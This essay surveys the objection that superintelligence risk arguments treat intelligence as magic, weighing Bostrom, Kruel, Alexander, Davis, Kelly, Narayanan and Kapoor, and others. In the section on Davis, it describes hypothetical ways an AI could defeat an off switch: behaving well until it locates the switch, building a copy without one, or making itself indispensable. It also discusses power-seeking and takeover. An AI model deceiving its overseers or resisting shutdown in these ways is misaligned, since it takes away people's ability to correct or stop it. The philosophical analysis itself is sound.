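# The objection that superintelligence risk arguments treat intelligence as magic

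## The argument that greater intelligence means loss of human control

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that machines much more intelligent than people could take control of the future away from humanity, and perhaps kill everyone. Critics often reply that this argument treats intelligence as magic. They say "intelligence" stands for an unexplained power with no stated limits, so a defender can answer any proposed obstacle by saying that something so intelligent would get around it. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a polemical online essay, sums up the complaint as "You can explain anything using intelligence". Whether this "magic objection" succeeds depends on which step of the risk argument it targets.

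Writers on AI risk give the argument in different forms. Reduced to its bones, it runs:

1. AI systems will come to far exceed humans in intelligence.
2. A gap of that size would let them prevail over human opposition.
3. Their aims may conflict with human aims.
4. So humans could lose control of their future to AI.

The kind of system described in premise 1 is usually called a "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms of much of the later debate, used the word for a mind that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that "virtually all" excludes a chess program that beats every human alive, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom's definition also does not imply perfection. No mind can beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because correct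 play guarantees at least a draw. The definition covers only cognitive performance, not armies, money or control, so premise 2 has to be a separate step.

The risk argument uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, but American readers may meet the word in a looser one. A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the order kept the old statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, including a spam filter.

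### Where the magic objection lands

The case for premise 1 rests partly on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it with each round. It also rests on the record of AI progress. When Scott Alexander wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*, a lay introduction, in 2016, no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Two days after the release, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could hardly keep control alongside superintelligence "1000x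 smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). Wang moves directly from the gap in capability to the loss of control, and the magic objection concerns the missing steps between them.

The objection therefore targets premise 2, the power premise. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning for this premise. A superintelligent system would surpass people in strategic planning, speed, memory, pattern recognition and persuasion, so it could anticipate and counter their attempts to restrain it. Once it began to act against human interests, people would find it virtually impossible to regain control. People who worry about AI in public argue in much the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of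 the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records six chains of argument from four speakers in which a far more intelligent entity can "model, predict, and exploit" lesser ones, and humans therefore cannot control it, bargain with it or contest it. The study documents this reasoning but gives no evidence that it is sound. A critic will want to know how accurate the machine's predictions would be and what means it would have to exploit people.

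Alexander offers an analogy instead of a mechanism. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep lions in zoos, and intelligence is the only advantage people have over them. The FAQ also acknowledges that a single human dropped among lions with no materials for building anything would be eaten. Alexander answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilization around it to manipulate, through people and computer networks. This is a fair answer, but the analogy then supports a claim about intelligence combined with access to other people's tools, rather than intelligence alone.

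Other versions of the argument put the power premise in different places, where it is easy to miss. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a version by the researcher Joe Carlsmith with six premises: (1) powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents, whose objectives do not lead them into behavior their makers never intended, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over humans; (5) this will scale to humanity's full disempowerment; and (6) such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The fifth contains the power premise. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) uses only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.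 "Extremely powerful" here means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so anyone who supports the first premise by pointing to rising intelligence has to argue separately that intelligence leads to that power.

A person can accept the power premise in full and still reject the conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues list four "survival stories", ways in which humanity might come through:

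- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems arrive, but their goals keep them from destroying anyone.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

In the first two stories, the dangerous systems never exist, and in the third there is no conflict of aims. Only the last story limits, in a way, what such a system could do without being stopped.

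Thorstad's own objection concerns what AI agents would want, and it applies whether or not they would succeed in taking power if they tried. Bostrom and others argue for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other things matter too. To get from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, proponents must show that AI agents would want power badly enough to disempower everyone for it.

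Conversely, rejecting the power premise as absurd does not rule out catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes humans losing influence over the economy, culture and states as AI displaces people from each, with no moment at which a machine defeats human opposition. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse, such as a small group making a pathogen with AI's help, as a separate pathway that does not depend on superintelligence. So the magic objection, if it works, removes only one argument for catastrophic risk, although it is the most discussed one.

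### Three things people call intelligence

Part of the trouble is that the word "intelligence" ordinarily covers a set of human mental abilities, such as learning, reasoning, solving problems, using language and inventing things. It is unclear whether these add up to one quantity. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a challenge, which they trace to the philosopher David Chalmers, that these abilities may not form a single quantity. If so, "far more intelligent than humans" might have no definite meaning, even for a machine that beats people at many particular tasks. Bostrom's partial answer is to imagine a mind that thinks human thoughts a trillion times faster, which would be superior in a clear sense.

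Psychologists also use "intelligence" to mean what a test measures, expressed as a score. An IQ score ranks people against each other, and is little guide to how a person, let alone a machine, would do at something the test leaves out. IQ predicts some life outcomes, though less than one might think. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful sum but far from enough to give them control of the world.

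AI researchers often use "intelligence" to mean success at reaching goals. Shane Legg's 2008 dissertation, quoted in Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, treated it as how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a related definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is assigning high probability in advance to what then happens. Anyone can score predictions against the facts, so good predictors with the same information tend to agree. Steering is acting to bring about a chosen outcome, and two equally skilled minds may steer toward opposite outcomes, like generals on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which reaches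 checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

The definition suits machines because it does not require them to resemble people internally. But it also makes "intelligent" mean nearly the same as "gets what it wants", so someone who agrees that AI will be more intelligent, in the sense of passing harder tests, may seem to have agreed that it will get its way. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, and hearing in reply that by this standard Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world. Whether the risk argument relies on the same shift in meaning, and is therefore true by definition, is a separate dispute.

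### Intelligence, knowledge, resources and power

Suppose a woman moves to a new town and wants to open a bakery. Her intelligence shows in how well she works out what people there would buy and how fast she learns from a bad week. Her knowledge includes recipes and licensing rules, which she could be brilliant and not know. Her resources are her savings, an oven, and a cousin willing to work early mornings. Her power here is her ability to get the bakery open despite any obstacles. The clerk who stamps the permits can still stop her, even if he is the least intelligent person in the town hall.

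People confuse these things because having one can help you get another. She can read up on the rules, charm an investor, or find a street where she needs no permit. The power premise is that enough intelligence will bring the rest, soon enough to matter and despite people's efforts to prevent it.

Grace doubts that the human case supports this. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of the 21st century. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across an ocean. Bob's advantage comes from intelligence, but almost all of it belongs to the many people who lived between them, who found things out and passed them on, and to the banks, networks and institutions that let strangers cooperate. By the same reasoning, a machine somewhat smarter than one person should not be expected to outdo a society. The Manhattan Project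 took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

Grace does not take this as a refutation. AI systems can read much of what humanity has written down, and Grace's best guess is that they would be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating with one another. If so, correcting the mistake about human success may leave the conclusion roughly unchanged. Whether people would listen to the systems, or let them own things or hold office, is still an open question. Grace adds that the quantity of machine thinking matters as well as its quality. Systems that together slightly surpass von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilizations probably could.

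Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. A reader objects beneath the essay that if intelligence benefits groups, then thousands of near-identical copies of one capable AI, sharing a goal, are just the sort of group that should benefit. This is a good reply, but it supports only the claim that a large, coordinated population of machines would be powerful, not the claim that a single superior mind would prevail by thinking harder.

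### What it would take to be wrong

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as what separates science from pseudoscience. A claim that fits every outcome gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. *The Futility of Intelligence* compares "intelligent" with "fast". Someone who predicts that a cheetah will win a race because it is very fast can time it the day before. If the cheetah then runs at that speed and loses to a slower animal that had no head start, the explanation was wrong. If "fast" just meant "wins races", no result could show that the explanation was wrong. The magic objection is that "intelligent" in the power premise is like "fast" in this second sense. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares from the AI company Mechanize, makes the related complaint that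 they do not offer "a testable theory that can be falsified with data".

More careful wording would remove only part of the difficulty. The power premise is about what an agent would do if it existed, and no such agent exists to observe. Both sides expect people to stay in charge as long as nobody has built a superintelligence, so the fact that they still are supports neither side. Experiments on weaker systems help only if we also assume something about how their behavior carries over to stronger ones. Nobody should want to test the premise directly, because if it is true and the agent's aims conflict with the experimenters' aims, the experimenters would lose control.

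The premise may be hard to test, but that does not make it unfalsifiable. For most of the gaps on the list, Grace sketches a world in which that gap turns out to matter. In one, many AI systems strive for various things but gain little power because they own no property, have no vote and are widely distrusted. If that lasted several decades, with systems that clearly surpassed people at nearly everything and were trying to gain power, it would be strong evidence against the premise. A defender might then say that the systems had not been intelligent enough. Unless the defender had named a threshold beforehand, that reply would prove the critics right that the argument treats intelligence as magic.

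Defenders have three main replies to the objection. First, they argue that one can predict a winner without predicting the moves, as when betting on Stockfish against an amateur. Second, they argue that a much more capable agent would probably find methods its opponents cannot name, just as the lions in Alexander's example could not have guessed at nuclear weapons. Third, they argue that the danger does not require unlimited power, because a lead big enough to dominate all opponents combined, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, would be sufficient. Critics dispute whether the definition of intelligence already contains the conclusion, how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, and how much physics and computation limit any mind. The two sides also disagree about what the history of technological surprises shows, what evidence could settle the matter, and how much detail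 people who predict catastrophe owe to those who doubt it.

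## The charge that intelligence is treated as magic

People who complain that AI risk arguments treat intelligence as magic mean different things. Some think the word "intelligence" explains nothing. Others think it explains something, but that risk writers claim unlimited power for it, assume without evidence that it can grow forever, or forget that a capable system still has to get power from somewhere. Critics often run these complaints together, though a good answer to one may not answer the others. For instance, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) write in *AI as Social Technology* that speculative nonfiction treats artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what a human mind can do) as a kind of alchemy, a universal solvent that will dissolve the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. One could object to that picture on any of the four grounds.

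### An explanation with nothing inside

In March 2012, Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, posted *The Futility of Intelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many of the early arguments about AI risk took shape. He argued that the word "intelligence" explains nothing, partly by parodying Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). Yudkowsky had attacked people who explain a mind by calling it "emergent", arguing that the word makes them feel they have learned something but lets them predict nothing new. Kruel kept the structure and much of the wording but replaced "emergence" with "intelligence". If the concept at the center of Yudkowsky's warnings about AI fails his own test for empty explanations, he has to give up the test or improve the concept.

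The test has two versions. In the first, the reader deletes the word "intelligence" from a claim. For example, the claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world becomes the claim that an AI will invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. Kruel asks what has been lost. In the second version, the reader replaces "intelligence" with "magic". The claim is then that superhuman magic will use the internet to get hold of physical machinery and more computing power. According to Kruel, the original and altered sentences are consistent with exactly the same outcomes.

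Kruel would accept an explanation that names a procedure. If someone says that quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, sorted a list, a programmer can work out that a million shuffled items would take about 25 million comparisons on average, and can say which lists would take far longer. The programmer couldn't work out either if told only that a thinking machine sorted the list.

The deletion test is weaker than it looks. As one commenter noticed, it works on the nanotechnology sentence only because that sentence already names the means. Consider instead the claim that an AI will use its intelligence to take over the world by doing something no human could foresee. Most unforeseeable acts do not end in world conquest, so the AI needs some ability to find the few that do, and that ability needs a name. The test would also rule out words nobody objects to. Deleting "her strength" from "a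 firefighter uses her strength to lift a beam" leaves the same event, but her strength explains why she could lift it and a child could not.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ* and was posting as Yvain at the time, made the cheetah comparison in reply to Kruel. Saying that the cheetah won because it was fast rules out a head start and rivals who were not trying. Alexander argued that "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" similarly rules out bigger armies, better weapons and luck. Both explanations could be taken further, for instance to the cheetah's muscles and metabolism, but people do not normally demand the lowest level of explanation. Nobody begins an account of the First World War with the electrons in the assassin's brain. Alexander considers an explanation empty when it accounts for something by pointing to something else on the same level.

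I think this is enough to defeat the strong claim that "intelligence" explains no more than "magic". Kruel then retreated to a narrower claim in a follow-up post, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*. He granted that the word has some explanatory power but said it is too vague for estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how big that advantage would be. He compared it to *Star Trek*, whose writers, according to the television writer Ron Moore, typed "tech" into a script wherever the plot needed a way out and left science consultants to fill in the words later. A reader answered that a vague statement can still have meaning. Hearing "your keys exist" doesn't help someone looking for their keys, but hearing "your keys do not exist" would tell them something new.

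That is true, but the risk argument depends on how large the advantage is. A cheetah's speed can be measured, and the measurement holds from one race to the next. Another commenter pressed Alexander on the lack of any such measure for generals. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and credits his own genius. If each battle was a coin toss, one general in sixteen would have the same record, so it is hard to tell a skilled general from a lucky one.

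Alexander replied that, if skill and luck start out equally likely, four wins make skill about 93 percent likely. The sum is easy to check. Let *p* be the share of generals who have the skill, and *s* the chance that a skilled general wins an even battle. After four wins, the probability of skill is

*s*⁴*p* / (*s*⁴*p* + (1 − *p*)/16).

If *p* is one half and a skilled general never loses, this comes to 16/17, or about 94 percent. If only one general in a hundred is skilled, the probability after the same four wins is 14 percent, and it falls to 6 percent if skilled generals win just 80 percent of their even battles. So the answer depends heavily on how common the skill is, which nobody can infer from the four battles.

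The commenter had reasons to suspect that people's initial estimates are too high. Investment companies open many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the survivors, whose records then look like evidence of talent. Even a general who is truly good at one kind of battle may have a skill that is useless elsewhere. While not denying that general intelligence exists, the commenter objected to treating it as a basic substance. "Being smarter" might instead be a summary of many details that somebody got right. Another participant suggested having the supposed genius write down detailed predictions beforehand, since such predictions rarely come true by luck. The same participant added that this would not work on a system that was trying to appear lucky.

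### Power without limit

The computer scientist Ernest Davis has no quarrel with the word. Reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objected to how much Bostrom gets out of it. He found three assumptions about intelligence in the book:

1. Intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a single, well-defined value.
2. A large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power.
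3. Large intelligence amounts to virtual omnipotence.

A footnote qualifies "infinite" to mean limited only by such things as the finite size of the universe. The single-quantity assumption matters mostly for how fast an AI would improve, while the other two assumptions concern what it could do once it had improved.

Bostrom supports the claim that power follows intelligence with the example of humans, who came to dominate the planet after a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity over their ape ancestors. Davis points out that a much larger increase, over the whole evolution of animals before humans, had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to people as a person relates to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant's brain weighs thousands of times as much as a mouse's, but elephants have never had much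 control over what mice do.

*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum reply, accuses Davis of confusing intelligence with brain size. The criticism has some merit, because Davis himself says that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across species, so he cannot use the elephant to show that more intelligence failed to bring more power. His example does show that the relation need not be smooth. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years with little gain in control over the world, and then one lineage gained an enormous amount in a short time. Bostrom needs another rapid gain above the human level. The past one makes that conceivable, but the long period of little gain before it is a reason to hesitate before extrapolating in a straight line.

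Alexander, arguing with Kruel, used the example of a dog commanding an army. An army with a human commander would beat it every time, and instruction from Clausewitz's *On War* would not help the dog. A chimpanzee would also do badly, and a five-year-old somewhat less badly. All three would be poor at chess and cooking too, which suggested to Alexander that these tasks draw on a general ability. He saw no reason for the pattern to stop at the human average. Kruel answered that people are already "Turing complete", meaning that a person with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any computation a machine can. On this view, an AI might be faster and less biased than a human, but the gap would be nothing like the one between a human and a dog.

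Davis makes a similar point about speed. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can, given ten times as long. This holds for problems with no deadline, but an opponent won't wait for A to finish. One commenter put to Kruel the figure of a machine that thinks a billion times as fast as a person. A person would need about 32 years to repeat one second of its thought, with a good chance of making an error. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* imagines a company whose owner finds a potion that makes the staff work ten times as fast. Its rivals would be foolish to take comfort in being able to do the same work eventually.

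For the omnipotence charge, Davis relies mostly on Bostrom's scenarios. In these, the AI quickly acquires technology and powers of persuasion beyond anything that existed before, and easily outwits the combined efforts of eight billion people to avoid being enslaved or killed. If its goals turn out to be good, it ends war and more or less eliminates the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Davis finds this messianic but, as the forum reply notes, does not explain why it is wrong. The reply adds that no government or corporation has yet managed to take over the world, which might point to a limit on how much power any one system can gather. Bostrom argues that human organizations lose efficiency as they grow because their members have their own aims and secrets leak, whereas the parts of an AI need not have separate aims.

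Davis calls general AI potentially dangerous and says he would not object to rules that stopped research far short of human intelligence. He proposes an off switch that the machine cannot reach, a hidden device that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade. He writes that the machine probably could not find out how the device worked and certainly could not prevent it from working. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* lists ways around the switch. The AI might behave well until it had located the switch, until it had built a second AI without one, or until so much depended on it that nobody dared to turn it off.

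The exchange is typical of the dispute. Every item on the list is something a clever agent might try, but none comes with an estimate of how likely it is to work. Davis's "certainly" is no better supported, because he knows as little as his critic about what the machine could discover and has assumed the answer that favors his own view.

*The Power of Intelligence*, a later forum post that takes the idea of superintelligence seriously, identifies the same assumption as Davis. It opens by saying that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to Davis that the danger does not depend on omnipotence.

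### Growth without limit

Even if a mind would have great power at some level of intelligence, it might be impossible to build, because intelligence may have a limit below that level. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised this possibility in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that fears of an AI takeover assume, among other things, that "intelligence can be expanded without limit", and that he could find no evidence for this. He argued that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason probably is too.

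Showing that intelligence has a limit does little to rule out danger, because the limit could be far above human intelligence. The speed of light is finite, for example, but it is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly asks a better question, which is why anyone thinks the limit is far above us. Humans may already be at the maximum or just below it.

A commenter on Kruel's essay suggested how extra intelligence might stop being of much use beyond some point. In checkers, perfect play by both sides gives a draw, so a person who had memorized a full solution could draw against any opponent, however intelligent. If dealing with the world is at all like that, and the best strategy is a long but finite list of fairly ordinary skills, then extra intelligence would help an agent learn the list faster but would be of little use afterward.

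Kelly accepts that machines and animals already surpass people at some things. A calculator beats anyone at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. His main claim is that intelligence has many dimensions, so different minds will exceed people in different ways, and none will exceed them in all. He supports this with the engineering rule that nobody can optimize everything at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each thing.

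*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, argues that he mistakes limits on evolved brains for limits on intelligence in general. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on roughly 20 watts. A data center has neither constraint, and it can hold any number of specialists.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of Kelly's picture. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors, most of which a person would not make, even where it is otherwise brilliant. Such a system would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires outperforming humans in virtually all domains. It might still be dangerous if it were strong in areas such as hacking and persuasion, but its opponents might also find and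 exploit one of its weaknesses.

Davis brings the single-quantity assumption to bear on speed. Bostrom would call it a simplification, he says, but without it the expected leap from human to far-beyond-human intelligence becomes much less convincing. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* replies that Bostrom plainly rejects a single scale. In a passage it quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and says that nobody would know what such a machine could do. It might be good at IQ tests and little else. But the reply admits that his model of growth treats intelligence as one number anyway. In that model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort going into the system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve further:

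d*I*/d*t* = *D*/*R*.

Suppose the AI does its own design work, so that *D* rises in proportion to *I*. What happens next depends on *R*.

| If recalcitrance *R* … | then intelligence *I* … |
|---|---|
| stays constant | grows exponentially |
| rises in proportion to *I* | grows by the same amount each year |
| rises with the square of *I* | grows ever more slowly, roughly as the square root of time |
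| rises without bound as *I* nears a ceiling | levels off below the ceiling |

All four are solutions of the same equation, so whether it predicts an explosion depends on the assumption about *R*. Kelly's essay includes evidence on that assumption from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is about as optimistic on AI as anyone. When Kelly asked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponentially growing inputs add levels at a steady rate. Kurzweil was still comfortable forecasting human-level AI in 2029, and steady growth can still reach high levels of ability if it continues.

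The forum reply suggests treating intelligence as a list of abilities, each with its own recalcitrance, and still expects rapid growth unless there is a bottleneck. This exception matters a great deal. If improving an AI requires both clever programming and the results of slow experiments, the experiments will limit the rate of progress, however clever the programming becomes.

Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking, because the necessary data don't exist yet and living cells take days, months or years to produce them. Simulations help, but they run faster than their subjects only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check against the real thing whether the omission matters. Kelly also says that physicists a thousand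 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

That last claim goes too far. Better thinkers get more out of old data, as Einstein did when he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades before. But Kelly is surely right that an AI would have to wait for many of its answers, and the delay would give people some chance of noticing its plan. He ends by granting that he could be wrong and that the chance of a runaway AI is above zero. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which he thinks is worth some preparation but should not govern everything else.

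### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing inflated claims about AI, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power over the world, which depends on what people let it do. They expect AI to become far more capable while people and organizations remain in control, with a growing share of human work devoted to maintaining that control.

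Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects of AI on the economy and society to take decades, because new capabilities have to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into a product, perhaps one that reads scans. A hospital decides to buy it, and then has to change how its staff work and settle who is to blame when the product is wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the same point, describing "a long causal chain" between better AI and any effect on society.

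Davis doubted that power keeps pace with intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that a very capable AI would be very valuable to its users, because in their view people still decide how much authority to give it. Patel makes a similar point when he objects to defining intelligence as success at reaching goals. By that definition, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived, but he had a party, a police force and an army, all staffed by other people.

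In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a view they call technological determinism, which holds that superintelligence will remake society by sweeping away everything that slows it down. People who hold this view see no need to study laws, organizations or habits, because they take superintelligence to be "all powerful". Kapoor and colleagues attribute it both to AI company executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and to the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities down. The magic objection is usually raised against the pessimists, but it applies to the optimists too.

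Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They want to know how trials could go faster, whether through computer testing or regulatory reform. This is sensible, but it makes their argument less reassuring about control, because people can ease bottlenecks and have more reason to do so when AI is useful. Hospitals, armies and companies that fear falling behind may quickly hand authority to AI systems, without the systems having to seize it.

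*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to conclude that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually, since the effects may be gradual only at first. I think the bigger gap in their argument is that adoption depends on people choosing to use something, while the power premise is about systems that act against people's wishes. An AI that could steal passwords, or talk an employee into giving it access, would skip some of the stages, but not all. It would still need electricity, working hardware, and people to maintain both.

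Narayanan and Kapoor say they are setting out a worldview and have not tried to answer every counterargument. They describe what they consider the median outcome and say they do not know what comes after the advanced AI they discuss.

### What the charges need in order to succeed

The charge that intelligence is an empty explanation holds only if defenders of the risk arguments can recognize superior intelligence solely by the fact that it won. If they can measure an ability on one set of tasks and use the measurement to predict results on quite different ones, then the term has explanatory value. Mechanize's demand for a testable theory is largely a demand for this kind of prediction. Even if the charge succeeded completely, it would not reduce the danger, because removing a reason to expect machines to prevail does not provide a reason to expect them to fail.

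Davis's charge of omnipotence holds only if the risk argument depends on unlimited power. Quoting Bostrom's most extravagant claims does not establish that, because the argument might still hold with more modest ones. Davis would also need an obstacle that a much more intelligent opponent could not overcome. He proposes an off switch, but its value depends on how well it withstands a capable opponent's attempts to defeat it.

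A limit on intelligence would support Kelly's objection only if it lay close to the human level in the abilities that decide conflicts, and if it applied to large numbers of fast copies working together as well as to a single mind. The objection could also succeed if each improvement became so much harder than the last that systems took generations to approach dangerous levels, which would give people time to respond.

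I think the most promising form of the objection is the distinction between capability and power, because it requires no theory about the limits of minds. It works only if the people who control money, machines and official authority keep that control even when giving it up would be profitable, and if AI systems cannot get much of it by theft or persuasion. Both conditions can change from one year to the next, so even if they hold today, they might not hold for a more capable system later.

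## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Four years before Kruel complained that "intelligence" explains nothing, Yudkowsky asked himself much the same question in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He admits that he does not know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make in a game. He then asks what his belief that Kasparov is a highly intelligent player leads him to expect, and whether that belief is just ignorance in disguise.

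Yudkowsky makes the problem harder by giving Kasparov an opponent, Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not quite good enough to compete for the world title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he can only guess the best move he can find, so he would make the same guess for either player. If he played out a game on paper from those guesses, Kasparov and Mr. G would have about the same chance of winning.

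Yudkowsky still expects Kasparov to win, which is a prediction about the final position. Every final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw, or a win for Mr. G, counting a player who resigns as having moved into a lost position. Yudkowsky believes Kasparov is the better player, so he puts more probability on a win for Kasparov than on a win for Mr. G, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the larger the difference. He cannot say which of the enormous number of possible final positions will occur. But roughly speaking, every position in which Kasparov has lost has a mirror image in which Mr. G has lost, and there are also draws, so "Kasparov wins" rules out more than half of the ways the game could end. Anyone can check the prediction by looking at the board after the game.

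Yudkowsky's other example is being driven to the airport in a distant city by a friend who lives there. He doesn't know the streets, so he cannot predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, but he is confident before he gets into the car that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and had to make different turns.

This is an odd way to predict something. Yudkowsky says that to work out precisely where the planets will be, one starts from where they are now and runs a model forward step by step. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin lies heads up on a table and is flipped over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each flip. The same shortcut also gives the answer for minute 37. Yudkowsky's model of his friend, however, gives the destination but none of the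 turns along the route, and it doesn't need the starting point.

The model works because the friend chooses the turns to reach the airport. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to drive it. He points out that his friend's knowledge of the city is a fact about the friend and the city together, and that he can believe it without knowing anything about the streets himself.

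In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why someone can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the rules are completely known and the moves settle the result. The rules determine what follows from every position, but no player can see all of it, and a stronger player sees more than a weaker one. A surprising move from a stronger player is therefore evidence about the position. If Stockfish gives away a knight for no visible reason, a sensible amateur concludes that there is a reason, but the same amateur would take the knight if a beginner had made the move.

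### Putting a number on the gap

Kruel's fallback position was that "intelligence" is too vague for estimating how big an advantage would be. In chess, the Elo rating provides an estimate. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predict and lose points when they do worse. If player A has rating *R*ᴀ and player B has rating *R*ʙ, then A's expected score is

*E*ᴀ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400)),

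where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favor by ten.

An extreme case would be a game between the program Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who reports a rating of about 1100 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* The gap is about 2,449 points. Dividing that by 400 gives 6.12, and 10 to the power 6.12 is about 1.3 million, so titotal's expected score is about 1 in 1.3 million. The expected score includes draws, so the chance of a win should be even lower.

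Nobody has checked this figure by playing millions of games against Stockfish. It is extrapolated from smaller rating gaps, and it depends on skill being mostly transitive: if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That is true of chess players whose ratings are far apart, but not of every contest, rock-paper-scissors being one exception. titotal calls such estimates crude and thinks the real chance is probably about that of stumbling on a bug in the program. Against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, the formula gives 1 chance in 24,000, but titotal suspects the result would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. When the formula gives a player so small a chance, most of the real chance of an upset comes from things the rating doesn't cover.

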